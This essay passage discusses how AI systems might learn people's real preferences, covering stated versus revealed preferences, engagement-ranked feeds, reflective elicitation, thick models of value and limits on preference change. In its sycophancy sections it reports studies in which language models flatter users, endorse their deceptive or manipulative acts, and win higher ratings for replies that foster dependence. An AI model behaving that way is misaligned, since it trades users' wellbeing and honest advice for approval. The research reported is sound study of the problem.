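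Statements are also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result seems to apply to them. An observer who knows everything the man would say still has to decide when he is sincere. The observer can't tell from the statements alone whether the man is more sincere in the morning than at night, and has to rely on assumptions about sincerity.

Psychologists have long known that what people say they prefer differs from what they do. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, connects this gap with machine learning and points out that people's circumstances may prevent them from acting on their values. A nurse who says she values time with her children but works every weekend may be insincere, or she may need the money. Trusting her statement over her choices would be right if she needs the money, but perhaps not if she is insincere. Li also mentions two experiments in which about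 half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference could not explain.

AI systems add another difficulty, because they can suggest the answers they then record. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) note that after a long conversation it is hard to tell which things a user would have said unprompted and which the user merely accepted. If an assistant asks a tired man whether he would like "a relaxing evening with friends", he will probably agree, and the assistant may then record that he wants to go to the tavern.

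Statements are still useful. We can't tell from the drinker's choices alone whether the craving term is 0 or 4, but the regret he expresses every morning is easier to explain if the term is large. He could be lying every time, but most people would need a reason to think so.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies often rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely each user is to click, reply or share. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this ranking with what users say they want. They collected the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each participant and the tweets the same person would have seen in a chronological feed. They then asked participants about tweets from both sets, including whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

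Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. The figures for hostility towards the other political side were 46 and 38 per cent. Participants did not prefer the algorithm's selection of political tweets, and said it made them feel worse about their political opponents.

This looks like the tavern example, because people reply to a post that infuriates them and the algorithm treats the reply as evidence that they want more. But the study compared clicks with survey answers, which may not be considered views either. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feeds contained less anger but possibly also fewer views from the other side. Someone who asks not to see opponents' posts may have thought carefully about how to spend his evenings, or may just dislike disagreement.

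Earlier research used a different test, letting people compare life with and without a feed. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment that took people off Facebook before the 2018 American elections. Participants followed the news less and became less polarised, but reported greater well-being. A system that relied only on their earlier use would have inferred that losing access made them worse off. The averages don't show that every user was better off without Facebook, and someone who values being informed over feeling cheerful might reasonably want it back.

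### Replies that people rate highly

People rate an AI reply soon after reading it, so their ratings may reflect how it made them feel more than whether it helped them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, meaning flattery or overly ready agreement, in AI replies to people who described something they had done and asked for advice. Replies from 11 language models endorsed the users' actions 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

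The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to an AI about a quarrel from their own lives. After a sycophantic conversation, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

This is strong evidence that ratings can reward replies that make people less willing to make up after a quarrel, but weaker evidence that the replies were bad for the people who liked them. Some participants may have been in the right, and some relationships are better left broken. To find out whether the replies were bad for them, researchers would have to ask the participants again months later, ideally after they had heard the other side.

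OpenAI met the same problem outside the laboratory. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered users too much. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

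Evidence about dependence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, lead them to value judgements that were not their own, or have them act against their own values. For example, someone might ask an AI what to text his girlfriend and send whatever it writes. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.

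The study measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, and someone who sends a message they didn't write may be glad to have sent it. But the correlation is awkward for developers who train on ratings, because it means ratings can favour a reply that decides for the user over one that helps the user decide.

### Reflection before feedback

If quick ratings are unreliable, developers could ask people to think before they give feedback. Blair and colleagues tested this in conversations about respectful behaviour. Participants first commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features each person was relying on, suggested others they might have overlooked, and asked whether these mattered.

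In the conversations, participants in the orchard study used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. Someone who at first cared only whether a character stayed on its own plot might, after seeing more examples, start to care whether it cleared away rubbish too.

The researchers used the conversations to predict each person's later judgements and were right 68 per cent of the time. A program trained on 30 labelled examples from each person was right 59 per cent of the time, and one trained on everybody's examples together did no better than guessing. So when people disagree about what a word means, researchers can learn more from a short conversation with each of them than from a large pool of labels.

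The second study was less favourable to the reflective method. Nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid harming someone. The reflective method reached 65 per cent accuracy, but an ordinary program trained on 30 examples from each person reached 79 per cent. The participants agreed with each other more than in the first study, and pooling their answers worked almost as well. Reflection seems most useful when people differ and data are scarce.

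Neither study tested whether reflection brought people closer to views they would keep. The conversations lasted about 15 minutes, and the participants labelled the examples straight afterwards. A better test of considered preferences would be to ask them again a month later, and to give some of them a different conversation to see whether they reached the same view.

### What refining one's values is worth

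Thinking takes time, so people need a way to decide when it is worthwhile. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that refining one's values before acting has positive expected value under two conditions. They use "refining" to mean dividing an option into more specific versions and working out how much one values each.

For example, a woman values an evening out at 6 and an evening at home at 5. She then realises that "an evening out" could mean a noisy bar or a quiet restaurant. She expects one to be worth 8 to her and the other 4, but doesn't yet know which. If she goes out without working this out, and is equally likely to end up in either, she can expect (8 + 4)/2, or 6. If she first works out which she prefers, she can choose it and get 8. Thinking is therefore worth 2 to her, whichever place she turns out to prefer.

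The first condition is that she doesn't expect refinement to raise or lower her average valuation of going out. If she already expected to value it less after thinking, she ought to value it less now. The second is that she thinks the specific versions might differ in value. If she were sure that all evenings out were equally valuable, thinking about them would gain her nothing.

When each round of thinking takes effort and brings less than the last, a person should continue as long as the expected gain from the next round is at least as large as the effort. If three rounds would bring gains of 2, 0.8 and 0.3, and the effort of each counts as 0.5 on the same scale, the person should stop after the second. This makes Locke's advice about how carefully to examine a choice more precise, though people still have to estimate the gain in advance.

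London and Mohseni also show that refinement can sometimes resolve a conflict between two values without anyone having to weigh them. A man who can't decide between cake for pleasure and fruit for his health may discover that a baked apple would please him more than the cake and be as healthy as the fruit. If there is no such dish, he still has to weigh pleasure against health.

The theorem doesn't help the drunkard who already knows what he values. London and Mohseni distinguish uncertainty about values from weakness of will, citing John Dewey and James Tufts, who held that uncertainty calls for reflection and weakness calls for strength of will. The theorem's first condition also becomes doubtful when somebody else leads the reflection. If a brewery's chatbot helps the woman refine her idea of an evening out, she should expect to end up valuing bars more, and the theorem no longer guarantees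 that the conversation is worth having.

### Richer descriptions of value

Edelman and his co-authors think better data about preferences won't be enough, because preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fashions. A ranking that puts work above family looks the same whether a woman loves her work or fears what her colleagues would say if she left at five. They add that correcting the preferences doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide which ones are distorted.

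Some researchers propose *thick models of value*, which record what a value is about and why the person holds it. One method, *Moral Graph Elicitation*, defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in deciding what to say to her, rather than whether they are for or against abortion. One person might want the advice to be supportive, and another might want it to help the girl think for herself.

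This method might show that the drinker values the tavern for the company. An assistant could then suggest a card game with the same friends at somebody's house. This would serve him better than recommending more wine or telling him to stay home alone, and neither his nine evenings out nor his promises to stop would have pointed to it.

*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial with 500 Americans in which 89 per cent felt the process represented them well. This shows that participants liked the process, but people also like flattering replies, so it doesn't show that an assistant built on their answers would advise them better. Edelman and his co-authors describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

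They compare their approach to a grammar, which limits how people can express themselves without telling them what to say. The comparison makes the approach sound more neutral than it is. If the definition excludes getting rich because money is only a means, then what a man values when he loves watching his savings grow doesn't count. He may be confused about what he wants, but anyone who applies the definition assumes this before asking him.

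*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, goes further and denies that preferences are the right foundation. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that these values can be too different to combine into one scale. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. As Li explains it, such systems would resemble tools built for a purpose. A hospital's assistant, for instance, would follow medical ethics, which nurses and doctors share even though their training differs in emphasis.

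Standards for a role are a good answer to the question of how an assistant should behave, and they can reduce how often it has to judge what is good for someone. A barman stops serving a drunk man without a theory of the man's deepest preferences, and an assistant could follow a similar rule. But the people who write the rules still need some account of what is good for customers, and they will have to get it partly from what customers want, enjoy and regret.

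### Limits on changing people

A system that learns what people want can also change what they want, and it may find this easier than satisfying them. If a video app is rewarded for time spent watching, it can find videos that suit a user or gradually turn the user into someone who watches anything. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat preferences as something that changes along with the rest of the world, partly in response to what the system does. They propose five limits on that influence:

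- The system should not set a person's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments and values.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- The system should change the person's preferences only so far and so fast.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

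The third limit compares how someone's preferences develop with the system and without it. Suppose we measure how strongly the drinker wants to go out on a scale from 0 to 1. Without interference, he would stay at 0.9 for three months. An assistant that helped him cut down might bring him to 0.8 in the first month, 0.6 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The differences from 0.9 add up to 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8, so a total limit of 0.5 would forbid the assistant from helping that much. The limit would allow an app that kept him at 0.9 by sending him a drinks voucher every evening, because its total difference would be 0.

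Kanwal and Tran recognise this problem. They say that comparing the assistant with no intervention is suitable for preventing manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, where leaving someone alone may do them more harm. One could compare the assistant with a good doctor instead, but then somebody has to decide what a good doctor would do.

A system could satisfy the second limit by making people grateful, as the sect did with the young man. The limits on speed and on false beliefs would rule out the crudest ways of doing this, but a system that worked slowly and told no lies might still evade all the limits. The proposal is still an untested mathematical outline, and it doesn't specify how to measure preferences or how much change to allow.

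### The case for plain preferences

Each of these proposals lets somebody other than the user decide more, such as which questions to ask, what counts as a value or how much change is acceptable. This is a reason to stay with plain preferences. Choices and statements are observable, so a customer who orders red wine and gets white can prove that the waiter made a mistake. If an assistant brings him water because it predicts he would want water on reflection, he has no comparable way to show that the assistant is wrong. Plain preferences also leave him in charge. He may choose badly, but he doesn't have to persuade a company that his wishes are the considered ones.

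The defence works well when little is at stake. An app can play the song someone asked for without a theory of happiness. Kanwal and Tran similarly think that systems with slight and temporary influence can use simpler models of preference, while those that stay with people and adapt to them need stronger safeguards.

Following choices works less well for the drinker, because the system acts on what he chooses at ten in the evening and ignores what he says at ten in the morning. It also relies on a theory about his good, since it assumes that craving doesn't distort his choices. And the company still selects and arranges the options he chooses from.

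But some choices are about other choices, and these are observable too. Beth's long walk around the doughnut shop shows which of her desires she would rather not act on, and nobody has to tell her what she really wants. The drinker gives the same kind of evidence if he asks his phone one morning to stop showing him the tavern's offers after six. A system that kept to this request in the evening would be giving his morning preference priority over his evening one. That priority is still a normative assumption, but he made it himself. He could be wrong, and on some evenings his friends' company might do him more good than another night at home.
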